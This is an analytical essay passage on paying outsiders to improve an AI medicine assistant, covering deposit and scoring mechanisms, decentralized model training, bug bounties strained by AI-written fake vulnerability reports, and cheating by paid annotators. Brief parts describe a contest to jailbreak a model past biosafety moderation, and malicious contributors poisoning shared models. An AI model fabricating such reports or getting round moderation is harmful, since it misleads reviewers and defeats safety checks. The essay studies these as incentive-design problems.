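With a large bounty, full deposits would be too expensive for most people, so the program settles in many small rounds. Suppose the bounty is $10,000 and the unit is $100, which makes 100 rounds. In the first round the program pays $100 per unit of loss, so Ana gains $6, Ben loses $3 and Carla gains $7. Anyone whose balance has fallen below $100 then drops out. Ben does, so from then on the program compares Carla's model with Ana's, and Carla gains only $4 a round. After 100 rounds, Ana has made $600, Carla has made $403 and Ben has lost $3, which still totals $1,000.

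The damage-and-repair scheme fails here too. A partner who raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.40 loses $20 in the first round, and the repairer gains $20. After that, the program ignores the damage.

But the rounds make gambling attractive. Ben lost $3 for raising the loss by 0.03, and would have earned $300 for lowering it by as much. Someone might submit a guess that has a 10% chance of lowering the loss by 0.03 and a 90% chance of raising it by 0.03. They would lose $240 on average under Abernethy and Frongillo's rule, but gain about $27 with the rounds. The program can also overpay. If the process had closed right after Ben's update, the program would have paid out $597 in total for an improvement priced at $300. Harris and Waggoner mention that contributors could deposit more than one unit, but say it isn't clear that contributors would benefit. The operator clearly would, because a deposit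 of $400 would keep Ben in for all 100 rounds and he would lose the full $300.

The other safeguards protect against cheating by the provider. A provider could write a test full of wrong answers and have a partner submit data to match. The partner would win back most of the bounty, and honest contributors would lose their deposits because their good data would score badly. The hashes prevent the provider from switching tests later, and the 10 revealed parts give contributors a chance to spot wrong answers before they risk any money. But if the provider plants wrong answers in 10 of the 100 parts, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of those parts is revealed.

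Finally, the program permanently locks up any unspent bounty. If it returned the money, a provider could write a test that nobody's data would help with, keep the data and get the bounty back. In the example, the program pays out $1,000 and locks up $9,000. Because the loss starts at 0.30, the program will lock up at least $7,000, so a cheating provider would have to win more than that from other people's deposits to come out ahead. Planting wrong answers would raise the starting loss and let a partner recover more of the bounty, but contributors can measure the starting loss on the revealed parts.

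Destroying $9,000 to pay out $1,000 makes sense only for a provider with no other way to earn trust. The medicine firm could get much of the same protection by publishing the hashes in advance and paying an outside auditor to check the test and the payments.

### Letting the current model judge

Harris and Waggoner also propose a mechanism called "deposit, refund, and take" for cases where nobody can supply test data. It uses the current model to check contributions. A contributor puts down a deposit with each example, such as a question and its answer. After a waiting period of perhaps a week, the contributor gets the deposit back if the model now gives the same answer. If it doesn't, other contributors can take shares of the deposit, but only if they have already had refunds, and their shares depend on how many. Harris and Waggoner hope that others will submit the right answer during the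 waiting period and outweigh a wrong one, much as Wikipedia's editors fix a bad edit.

The operator pays nothing under this mechanism. Honest contributors earn money only when others lose their deposits, so if everyone submits good data, nobody makes a profit.

The safest way to get a refund is to submit an answer the model already gives. Harris and Waggoner acknowledge that this could bias the model towards what it has already learned, and suggest that the operator reject examples that are too similar to earlier ones. The formula for sharing out lost deposits strengthens the incentive, because users with more past refunds can take a larger share. Suppose one user has had refunds for 90 answers that the assistant already gave, and a pharmacist has had refunds for 10 real corrections. A doctor then deposits $50 with a true correction, but gets no refund because a single example isn't enough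 to change the assistant's answer. A week later, the first user can take $45 of the doctor's deposit and the pharmacist can take the other $5.

*Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (Harris, 2020) tested the mechanism in simulations with one honest and one malicious contributor. The simulations used three simple models and three tasks: spotting fake news, telling cycling from running, and judging whether film reviews were positive. Every time, the honest contributor made money and the malicious one lost money, even though it was willing to deposit about twice as much.

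The simulations favored the honest contributor, who submitted data about six times as often as the malicious one and checked the model's accuracy on a test set before submitting, although the mechanism is meant for situations without a test set. The malicious contributor always gave the wrong label and never tried submitting data the model already classified correctly. Even so, one model's accuracy on the cycling task dropped sharply several times before it recovered. The mechanism may be good enough for a volunteer project where most of the data is sound anyway, but a firm whose assistant recommends medication doses should pay for a test set.

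### Who writes the test and who sees it

The people who write the test decide what counts as an improvement, so they shouldn't also earn money from the results. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models two people who can bet on an outcome they also help decide. If the second is likely enough to bet, the first chooses a price that lets them split a profit.

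*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proposes letting the same people bet on which of several language models is best at a task and submit the questions and answers that will settle the bet. Its main defence is dilution. The market closes after a fixed number of questions, so someone who supplies 10 out of 1,000 can move a model's score by at most one percentage point. The paper's proof covers people who hold back inconvenient questions. To catch made-up questions, the design relies on an AI judge, whose decisions other participants can challenge by staking money. Dilution fails if one person can supply 300 of the questions under different names, and a firm that already employs experts has little reason to take that risk.

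Leaks are a more ordinary danger. Anyone who obtained the test could submit its questions and answers as training data, push the assistant's loss from 0.20 to nearly zero and collect almost $2,000, even though the assistant might be no better at anything else. Hashes don't prevent this, because a dishonest provider can show the test to a friend. Harris and Waggoner withhold all results until the end to stop contributors from tuning their data to the test, so people may wait a long time to learn whether their work was any good. Abernethy and Frongillo suggest a compromise in which the operator reveals a random part of the test at intervals and bases payments on that part alone, after which it can't be used again.

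This makes good test data expensive. The medicine firm pays $40 for an expert check, so a test of 1,000 questions costs $40,000, while Ana, Ben and Carla earn $1,000 between them. The experts also have to get the answers right, since a contributor who teaches the assistant a true answer that the test marks as wrong will lose money. Because the loss is an average, a lie about a single product will barely change it.

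### Contributions that only help together

Payments also depend on the order in which people contribute. Suppose a hospital and a database company have similar records. Either set of records alone would lower the assistant's loss from 0.30 to 0.22, and both together would lower it to 0.20. Whoever contributes first earns $800 and the other earns $200, so each will hurry to be first.

Now suppose the hospital knows which medicines patients take together and the company knows which combinations are dangerous. Either set of information alone lowers the loss only to 0.29, but together they lower it to 0.20. Whoever goes first earns $100 and the other earns $900, so each will wait for the other.

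In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) study prediction markets, where people bet on future events. They prove that people reveal their information at the first opportunity when it overlaps, but hold it back for as long as they can when it is valuable mainly in combination. They explain that these results also apply to Abernethy and Frongillo's rule, with a few caveats. Choosing a different loss function doesn't always stop people from holding information back.

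*The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains that information of the second kind can also make bluffing profitable. A contributor first moves the model in the wrong direction to mislead the others, then profits later by correcting it. Someone who can update the model only once has no reason to bluff, so the firm could allow one update per person, if it can tell when two accounts belong to the same person. This limit wouldn't stop people from waiting. If the firm knows that the hospital and the company need each other's data, it could ask them to submit it together and divide the $1,000 themselves.

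A more general solution is to average each contributor's payment over every possible order, a method known as the Shapley value. In both examples, the hospital and the company would each get $500 and have no reason to hurry or wait. But the operator has to know how well the model would do with every combination of contributors, and 20 contributors make more than a million combinations.

*Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) treats the exact calculation as infeasible for language models and uses estimates instead. Data owners state what it costs them to share their data. The buyer favours those whose cost is low compared with the estimated quality and usefulness of their data, and pays each one it chooses roughly the most they could have asked for and still been chosen. No data owner loses money, so nobody needs a deposit. But the paper's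 formal definition of truthfulness concerns the costs owners report. The buyer has to rely on its own estimates of quality to keep bad data out, and a clever owner will try to manipulate those estimates.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a dataset improves a language model, partly by training stand-in models that take less compute to train. Its estimates ranked datasets much better than row or word counts did. However, the study was very small, and the "true" values it compared the estimates with also came from stand-in models.

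### Strangers training a language model for money

In 2022, paying people according to their contribution was still mostly a research idea. *Decentral and Incentivized Federated Learning Frameworks* (Witt, Heyer and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 40 blockchain-based schemes that reward people for helping to train a shared model, and found none ready for real use. One difficulty is that when a system combines many people's updates, you can't tell from the result who helped.

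A system called Gauntlet has since paid strangers for reducing a language model's loss. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join, and the system paid in tokens with real market value. Contributors supplied the computing power to train copies of the model on text, then submitted proposed changes to the model. A validator measured the model's loss before and after applying a scaled-down version of a change.

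These measurements were too noisy to set payments directly. A contributor could get very different scores for doing the same thing in two consecutive rounds. But the ranking of contributors within a round was fairly reliable, so the validator compared five contributors at a time and kept a running rating of each, as chess federations do for players. The ratings determined each contributor's share of a common pot. This solved the noise problem, but total payments no longer tracked total improvement.

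Gauntlet also deals with damage differently, adding only the changes from the 15 top-rated contributors to the model each round, so a saboteur would first have to earn a good rating. It also scales every change to the same size so that none can dominate. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet can still miss malicious behaviour, and that one bad change may get through before the contributor's rating falls.

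Contributors could also earn money by copying, because everyone's changes were visible to everyone else. The validator therefore assigns each contributor different text and checks whether their change improves the model more on that text than on other text. The payment formula also squares the scores, so someone with ten graphics chips earns more by running one strong account than ten weak ones.

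The finished model did about as well on three standard tests as one the researchers trained conventionally. In 2026, the same method produced a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broadly competitive with Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size, which was old by then. At least 70 participants took part, and the system used changes from an average of 17 of the 24 active at any one time. The organisers expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so participants were unlikely to be casual contributors.

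Gauntlet's main limitation for buying corrections is that it scores contributors on text from the training set instead of hidden test data. Contributors earn money if the model gets better at predicting that text, whether or not the text is true. Adapting the method to corrections would mean replacing that text with expert-checked answers, which are much scarcer.

Noise becomes a bigger problem as a model improves and has less left to gain. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) compares two ways of paying 30 simulated contributors, some of whom submitted random noise, to train a small model that reads handwritten digits. One paid in proportion to a contribution's measured quality, and the other paid the same amount for every contribution above a fixed threshold. Late in training, noise regularly passed the threshold and was paid as much as honest work, while the proportional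 method continued to penalise it.

The medicine firm should therefore pay in proportion to the improvement, and only for contributions large enough to show up clearly on its test. A hospital network with 50,000 checked questions and answers would be a good candidate because it can afford a deposit, the firm knows who it is, and its data might lower the loss by several percentage points. A pharmacist who has noticed one wrong dose should get a fixed reward instead.

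## Screening open submissions: what bug bounties teach

When the medicine firm pays a pharmacist a fixed reward for reporting a wrong dose, it is running something close to a bug bounty, in which a software company pays outsiders who find security flaws in its products and report them privately. Anyone can send in a report, and someone at the company has to check whether it is true. AI has made checking much harder, first by writing convincing reports of flaws that didn't exist, and more recently by finding real flaws faster than people can deal with them.

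### How a bug bounty works

The company publishes a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for, and a scale of rewards. Google's bounty for its open-source software, for example, offered between $100 and $31,337 depending on the severity of the flaw and the importance of the project, according to Poireault's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

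Incoming reports go through triage, in which reviewers reject the bad ones and judge how serious the others are. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. His *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes how a team of seven experienced maintainers handled curl's reports. Someone usually replied within an hour. The team quickly dismissed most reports, and for the rest it questioned the reporter and ran any test code. If the flaw was real, the team and the reporter agreed on a severity level and worked out a first fix.

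The company pays only after it has confirmed the flaw. If several people report the same flaw, it normally pays only the first, so nobody can earn money by repeating a known problem.

### Which parts work for an AI's answers

The medicine firm can copy much of this. It could limit the scope to doses, interactions and warnings, and pay more for an error that could kill someone than for one about the colour of a tablet. But it should decide how serious each error is itself, because paying more for serious errors encourages people to exaggerate. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

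The rule on duplicates needs more thought because one underlying error in a language model can make hundreds of answers wrong, whereas a flaw in a program usually sits in particular lines of code. A contributor who discovers that the assistant gives the wrong maximum dose for a drug could ask about it per day, per tablet and per kilogram, and claim $100 each time. To prevent this, the firm could wait until it has repaired the first error, then rerun the other questions and count every answer the repair fixed as a duplicate.

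Reproducing an error is also harder, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. OpenAI's rule that an attack on an agent must work in at least half of all attempts is one solution, but the company has to run the attempts itself. If an assistant gives a wrong dose 30% of the time, it has about a 15% chance of doing so at least five times in a batch of ten attempts. A contributor who runs ten batches has about an 80% chance of getting at least one that seems to meet the threshold, and could submit only that one. Requiring half is also too strict for dangerous errors, because at a 30% error rate, about 300 of every 1,000 people who ask about that dose get the wrong answer.

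The bigger difficulty is that repeating a question shows what the assistant answers but not whether the answer is wrong. If a short test program makes curl crash, no expert is needed to confirm it. The medicine firm can check a dose almost as easily, but a claim about joint pain is harder to check.

Even in software, a test doesn't settle how much a fault matters. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a single email that Anthropic, which scans important open-source programs for free, sent the curl team in November 2026. It listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit), with code to reproduce them. The team accepted only five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Most of the reports described the code's behavior correctly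 but were wrong about whether it was a security problem. A firm that pays by severity will face the same arguments over answers that are inaccurate but probably harmless.

### What AI companies will pay for

Bounties for AI behaviour mostly don't cover questions of fact. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers hijacked agents, leaks of the company's confidential information, and weaknesses in its accounts and platform. It pays up to $7,500 for reports of severe, consistently reproducible problems that include clear suggestions for fixing them, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

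According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI won't pay for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, if it only produces rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. A wrong dose could conceivably qualify, but a contributor who reports one can't count on being paid.

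OpenAI ran a narrower contest from April to June 2026. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. People had to apply to take part. Because OpenAI chose the questions in advance, entrants couldn't argue about what counted as a success, and OpenAI didn't have to decide whether anyone's view of the world was correct.

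Google sends reports about its AI products to a separate AI bounty. It has also added reward categories to its Chrome bounty for problems in the browser's AI features (Google, 2026). An operator that wants to pay for factual corrections can use the same procedures as these programmes, but it needs its own way to establish what is true.

### The curl bounty

Curl's bounty opened in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that handles reports for many organisations, and worked well for its first five years. Stenberg's figures from late 2024 show 477 reports, of which 73 were vulnerabilities, 92 were ordinary bugs and 311 were neither. The average reward was $1,220. The bad reports did little harm because the team could usually dismiss them within minutes. A few people provided most of the value, and one researcher, Harry Sintonen, earned 25 of the 69 rewards.

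In 2025 the share of reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to below 5%, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). By the middle of that year, about a fifth of submissions were obviously AI-written junk. The quality of the others had fallen too, presumably because AI had misled some of their authors.

A May 2025 report shows why these were harder to dismiss than the old kind. It described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages, and included a demonstration and the output of a debugging tool. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), the supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was fake.

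Each report occupied three or four members of the curl team for half an hour to three hours. At a 15% success rate, they had to read between five and six other reports for every vulnerability. At 5%, they had to read 19, which takes at least 28 hours of combined work if three people spend half an hour on each. Some members had only about three hours a week for the project.

Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up on rewards. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and after that nobody did, since admitting it could only hurt them. He banned people who sent junk reports, but they could open a new account the next day. HackerOne also lowers a reporter's reputation score when a project rejects a report as baseless, which matters to people with a good score but not to someone with a new account. Public ridicule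 worked slightly better but still not well enough, probably because it too depends on people having a reputation to lose.

The project stopped paying on January 31, 2026. By then it had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and researchers had received over $100,000.

### After the rewards ended

Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem. Rewards ran from $500 to a theoretical $10,000 for a critical flaw, which he thought was why so many reporters called their findings critical. But the evidence was mixed even then. According to HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby and Rails, had seen no similar surge. And at a talk Stenberg gave about the problem in February, one audience member came from a project that had seen a 600% increase in such reports despite never offering a bounty.

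Later events don't settle whether ending the bounty reduced junk reports. On February 4 Stenberg thought it might not make much difference. Later that month, in a post now archived alongside *The pressure* (2026), he wrote that the flow of reports had dropped substantially. But the project had also left HackerOne when it ended the rewards, so the people sending junk may not have found the new address. On March 1 the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

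The reports came back too, but this time they were good. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that in April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% were vulnerabilities. Many of the others identified real bugs. When someone asked online what the project had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". By October, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), invented reports had practically disappeared, and all of the hundreds of recent submissions had involved AI.

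Google's experience with rewards was different. *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (CSO Online, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Google began requiring stronger proof for its open-source bounty, because many AI-written reports contained made-up ways to trigger a flaw or described flaws with little effect on security. That wasn't enough, and on October 1 Google stopped accepting most new reports until 2027, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Poireault).

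Curl stopped paying for reports and got good ones, while Google kept paying and got bad ones. Money attracting junk may partly explain the difference, but the two projects probably aren't counting the same thing. Even in its good period, curl confirmed only about one report in six as a vulnerability, so a stricter judge could have called the vast majority of its reports invalid too. The safest conclusion is that ending payment removes one reason to send junk, and that curl, at least, still gets plenty of good reports without paying. But curl is famous, so finding a flaw in it helps a security researcher's reputation, while a pharmacist gets no such benefit from correcting a medicine assistant.

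### Making bad reports cost something

Stenberg thinks the bounty made it too easy to be a nuisance "with little to no penalty". A deposit supplies that penalty, even for people who use disposable accounts, because each new account requires another deposit.

In the medicine firm's scheme, reviewers accept 20% of invented errors, which cost $1 each to produce. Suppose contributors put down a deposit of D with every submission, and get it back only if the reviewers accept the correction. Then

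expected profit from an invented error = 0.2 × $100 − 0.8D − $1 = $19 − 0.8D.

Once the deposit, D, exceeds $23.75, each invented error loses money on average, so it no longer matters that someone can invent thirty an hour. An honest contributor, whose corrections the reviewers accept 90% of the time, expects to make $60 − 0.1D, or about $57.60 at that deposit. On average, the deposit costs someone who invents errors eight times as much as it costs an honest contributor.

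This is a much smaller deposit than the ones that guard against damage to a model's test score, since it has to outweigh only the hope of a $100 reward. It depends heavily on how good the reviewers are, however. If they accept a share q of invented errors, the deposit has to be larger than

($100 × q − $1) / (1 − q).

The table gives this minimum for several values of q, along with the profit of two honest contributors who each spend $30 on a correction. Reviewers accept 90% of the expert's corrections and 70% of the less experienced contributor's.

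| Invented errors that reviewers accept | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum deposit | $10 | $23.75 | $65 | $147.50 |
| Expert's profit per submission | $59 | $57.63 | $53.50 | $45.25 |
| Less experienced contributor's profit | $37 | $32.88 | $20.50 | −$4.25 |

Falling AI prices barely change these figures. Even if inventing an error cost nothing, the minimum deposit at 20% would rise only to $25. But if AI makes invented errors more persuasive and reviewers start accepting 60% of them, the firm needs a deposit so large that it drives away honest people who are sometimes wrong. The firm would then gain more from better checking than from a bigger deposit.

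A deposit also does less to deter people who sincerely believe a false report. Stenberg thought many of the people who sent junk reports to curl wanted to help and trusted what a chatbot had told them. Someone who is 90% sure of a correction expects to lose only about $2.40 of a $23.75 deposit, even if the correction is wrong. Losing the deposit once or twice should teach them to be more careful, but reviewers still have to read those first reports.

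### Whom a deposit keeps out

Stenberg considered a refundable fee in 2025 but rejected it because it seemed hostile for a project that wants to hear from everyone, and because neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it. When he ended the bounty, he added that taking payments from many countries would create work and disputes, and that a fee would stop some people from reporting genuine findings.

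The administrative burden is lighter for the medicine firm because it already pays contributors. Losing honest contributors is a more serious concern. A nurse with ten corrections waiting for review would have $237.50 tied up, which matters much more on a low income or where wages are low. Some people will refuse on principle to pay a company for the chance to fix its mistakes, and they may be the volunteers the firm most wants to keep.

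The firm could soften the rule by returning deposits for honest mistakes, but then anyone whose submission was rejected would have a reason to claim they had made one. HackerOne has this problem with its reputation scores. A report closed as "not applicable" carries a penalty and one closed as "informative" doesn't, so reporters argue for "informative". If reviewers returned the deposit for half of the invented errors they rejected, the minimum deposit would have to double to $47.50.

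A firm that keeps the lost deposits also has a reason to reject good corrections. It could instead give the money to charity or use it to pay an outside expert to hear appeals. Explaining every rejection also helps. Curl's team does this, and it tries to publish even the reports it rejects so other people can judge whether the rejections were fair.

Instead of requiring a deposit from every newcomer, the firm could let them choose between depositing $25 and waiting for an expert to check their correction, which would cost the firm $40. If the expert catches nearly every made-up correction, people who submit them have almost no chance of being paid. The firm would spend more on newcomers who choose the expert check, but it could limit the expense by sending the expert only corrections that its ordinary reviewers had already accepted.

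### Reputation, invitations and limits

Several programmes have tried to keep out junk reports without charging a fee. Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, received over 30 reports in the month to January 15, 2026, more than its volunteers could handle. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* set a minimum for the score HackerOne gives people based on the quality of their past reports. At first newcomers could still send in a few reports, but from February 19 those without a score had to contact the team through a chat channel instead. A reputation rule like this places no burden on honest people who already have a record, but it makes it hard for newcomers to build one.

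A company can restrict submissions further by choosing who may enter, as OpenAI did in its contest on biological questions. This suits a task that requires particular skills and could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but not a search for wrong doses, because the person who notices one may be a patient nobody would have thought to invite.

Since June 2026, Apple has instead capped the number of reports each researcher can have open at once (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*). Researchers who reach the limit reportedly have to wait 30 days, though they can ask for an exception. Apple can also suspend a researcher's open reports for 180 days if they repeatedly submit AI-generated claims they haven't tested.

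Bynario, a seven-person security firm in Milan, hit the cap after ChatGPT helped it find more than 50 possible flaws in Apple's Mac software in three weeks. The cap delayed findings that included a real flaw in screen sharing that could expose protected data. Apple later contacted Bynario, fixed the flaw and credited the firm's founder.

One advantage of a cap on open reports over a daily limit is that contributors have to decide which findings are worth sending. Bynario's case suggests letting them swap a waiting report for a more urgent one. But a cap limits people only if they can't open more accounts, so it works best alongside a deposit or an identity check. The medicine firm knows its contributors' bank details, which makes fake accounts harder to run, though not impossible.

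Automatic tests can replace some of these restrictions. Curl runs about 200 automated checks on proposed code changes before anyone spends time on them, and when Stenberg ended the bounty, code changes were much less of a problem than reports. The medicine firm could have a program rerun the contributor's question and check that the cited document exists and contains the quoted passage. This would catch careless fabrications with almost no effort, but reviewers would still have to catch the more convincing ones.

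### Abuse from inside

None of these measures stops people who already work for the programme. *HackerOne discloses malicious insider incident, and nobody's surprised* (Cimpanu, 2022) describes a case from June 2022. A company using HackerOne complained that someone had contacted it outside the platform, in threatening language, about a flaw that closely resembled one it had already received. HackerOne first suggested a coincidence. After the customer persuaded it otherwise, HackerOne took less than a day to find the culprit, an employee who had worked there for two and a half months.

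The employee had been reading other people's reports and submitting them to the same customers from a second account to collect the rewards. Cimpanu reports that seven other companies paid, while HackerOne, as quoted by The Hacker News (2022), mentioned bounties for only "a handful" of reports. Researchers had accused HackerOne's staff of similar thefts three years earlier, but none had published proof.

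This kind of theft is attractive because the stolen report is true and will pass any test. At the medicine firm, a reviewer could reject a pharmacist's correction and have a friend submit it the following week. The firm can make this difficult by recording who opens each report, comparing new corrections with rejected ones, and paying the first person to submit a correction, even if a reviewer initially rejected it. HackerOne identified the employee from its records of what staff had viewed.

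People who build the product can also plant an error and arrange for someone else to report it. Suppose an editor at the medicine firm changes a dose in the reference text that the assistant consults, at a cost of $1 in effort. A friend then reports the error, with the same 90% chance of success as any other report of a real error, so the pair expect to make 0.9 × $100 − $1 = $89. A $23.75 deposit reduces this by less than $3. Barring staff from claiming rewards doesn't help if the friend has no other connection to the firm.

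A history of changes helps catch planted errors. Curl's team works out when each vulnerability entered the code. The medicine firm could likewise look up who last edited a wrong dose, then check whether one editor's mistakes keep earning money for the same contributor. This is easy when the error is in a reference text. An error that comes from the model's training may not trace back to a single edit, but few employees could plant such an error precisely enough to profit from it.

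### When true reports arrive faster than repairs

By the spring of 2026, curl's main problem had shifted from false reports to the number of reports. In May the team was receiving more than one a day, four to five times as many as in 2024, and halfway through a release cycle it had confirmed a record twelve vulnerabilities. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. During one week in October, the team received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter of October 24, 2026. From October 26 the project asked people to report minor vulnerabilities publicly so that more volunteers could help, even though this gives attackers a little more time to exploit them.

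Judging the reports is the slow part. According to the slides for Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), assessing an issue takes hours to days, while the repair is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Better reports take longer to assess because the team can't dismiss them at a glance. Several people also run the same AI tools and find the same flaws, so the team has to recognise duplicates that look quite different.

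Some organisations that pay for reports of flaws have responded by changing what they pay for. The Internet Bug Bounty, the shared fund that paid curl's rewards, had spent 80% of its money on discoveries and 20% on repairs. It paused new submissions because AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The pause also ended Node.js's rewards, since Node.js had no separate budget for them. Google has cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth of their former size, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek, but still pays up to $250,000 for a complete attack that chains several flaws.

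A deposit doesn't help when there are more true reports than the firm can check. If the medicine firm's experts can check 20 corrections a day and 30 genuine ones arrive, the backlog grows by 10 a day even if everyone is honest. The firm can hire more experts, narrow the scope to dangerous errors, or lower the price it pays.

Lowering the reward makes sense for errors that AI has made cheap to find. Suppose the cost of finding a real error falls from $30 to $3. At $100 per correction, an honest contributor would make $87 on each submission before any deposit. At $40, they would still make $33, and the deposit needed to deter invented errors would fall from $23.75 to $8.75. But a pharmacist who finds errors without AI, at $30 each, would make only $6. The firm should follow Google's example by cutting the reward for errors that anyone with a chatbot can find and keeping a high one for dangerous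 errors that take expertise to find.

The firm could also pay a bonus for corrections that are quick to check. AI tools now often supply the code needed to reproduce a software flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's work. When the AI gives a wrong dose, the equivalent of that code is the exact passage in the official prescribing information. A contributor who supplies the passage saves the firm's expert most of the search.

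## Checking paid annotation with audits and hidden test items

Most human input to an AI consists of short judgments, such as which of two answers is better. Many annotators earn a fixed amount for each judgment, so they earn more if they work faster and less carefully. Having an expert check every judgment would cost more than the judgments themselves, so operators check a sample. They can audit some of the work after annotators submit it, or mix in hidden test items, which are tasks that look ordinary but have known answers.

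### How annotators cheat

The crudest way to cheat is to click at random, which gives the right answer half the time when there are two choices. Other annotators paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. Some run several accounts, and some rent an account from someone who can pass the company's identity check.

The best measurement of chatbot use by paid online workers comes from research studies rather than AI training. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users who also worked on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants. They matched the chats to 712,930 tasks that the same people submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT on 1% of the submissions. Although 68% of them had used it on at least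 one, 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

That 1% could be too low, because three-quarters of these workers also regularly used other AI services, whose histories the researchers didn't have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the study covered only regular ChatGPT users. And some of the studies these workers took part in may have allowed AI.

Other sites can be far worse. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. They flagged 8% of the Prolific participants for chatbot use and 84% of those on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean a few people were running many accounts. Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm individual cases, but the gap between the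 sites is much too large to be chance.

Everyone in that survey had an approval rate above 98% on their site. That evidently means little, because Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the submissions that involved ChatGPT, almost exactly the same share as for the others. The researchers also paid for all 60 submissions in which the instructions had clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record.

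For large annotation firms, I found documented cases but no comparable rates. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., describes Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme, in which subject experts were supposed to help train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with gibberish, wrong information and GPT-written reasoning, and many still got paid. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets in which Scale AI had marked individual contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating".

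People also sell accounts for AI training work. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake ones. Scale AI has been fighting duplicate accounts for years, and has barred people in some countries from certain projects to curb cheating. In AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a seller starts to open an account on Outlier, a Scale AI platform, using a Spanish phone number and a service that makes him appear to be connecting from a home in Spain. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID, so their test doesn't show whether Outlier would have approved the account.

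### When an audit deters cheating

An audit deters someone who cares only about money if

chance of an audit × penalty > gain from cheating.

Suppose the medicine firm pays pharmacists $3 for each comparison of two answers, and reading the answers carefully takes $2 worth of effort. Someone who clicks at random saves that $2. If the firm audits 5% of comparisons and an audit always exposes cheating, the penalty has to be more than $40.

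In practice, an audit can only establish whether an answer was wrong. A random clicker is right half the time, and a careful pharmacist might be wrong 5% of the time. The condition then becomes

chance of an audit × penalty × (cheat's error rate − careful worker's error rate) > effort saved,

and the penalty for a wrong answer has to exceed $2 / (0.05 × 0.45), or about $89. Careful pharmacists will sometimes have to pay it too, at an average cost of 22 cents per comparison.

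At $40 each, these audits add an average of $2 to the cost of each comparison. Auditing only 1% would cut this to 40 cents but raise the necessary penalty to $444, the pay for 148 comparisons. The firm can impose that penalty only if it withholds that much pay or takes a deposit. Banning a worker who can rent another account for $50 amounts to a penalty of only $50.

Most people, however, don't cheat whenever they could gain from it. The workers whom Sehgal and colleagues studied had almost no risk of losing money, yet 99% of their submissions showed no help from ChatGPT. Santy and colleagues argue that ever tighter control can backfire, because it erodes people's own motivation and encourages shortcuts such as chatbots. An operator should therefore aim its checks at the few workers who do most of the damage, and audits can help find them. If the firm audits 5% of comparisons, it has a 92%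 chance of catching at least one wrong answer in a random clicker's first 100. For a careful pharmacist the chance is 22%, so the firm shouldn't ban anyone over a single mistake, but it could audit that person's work more often for a while.

### Hidden test items

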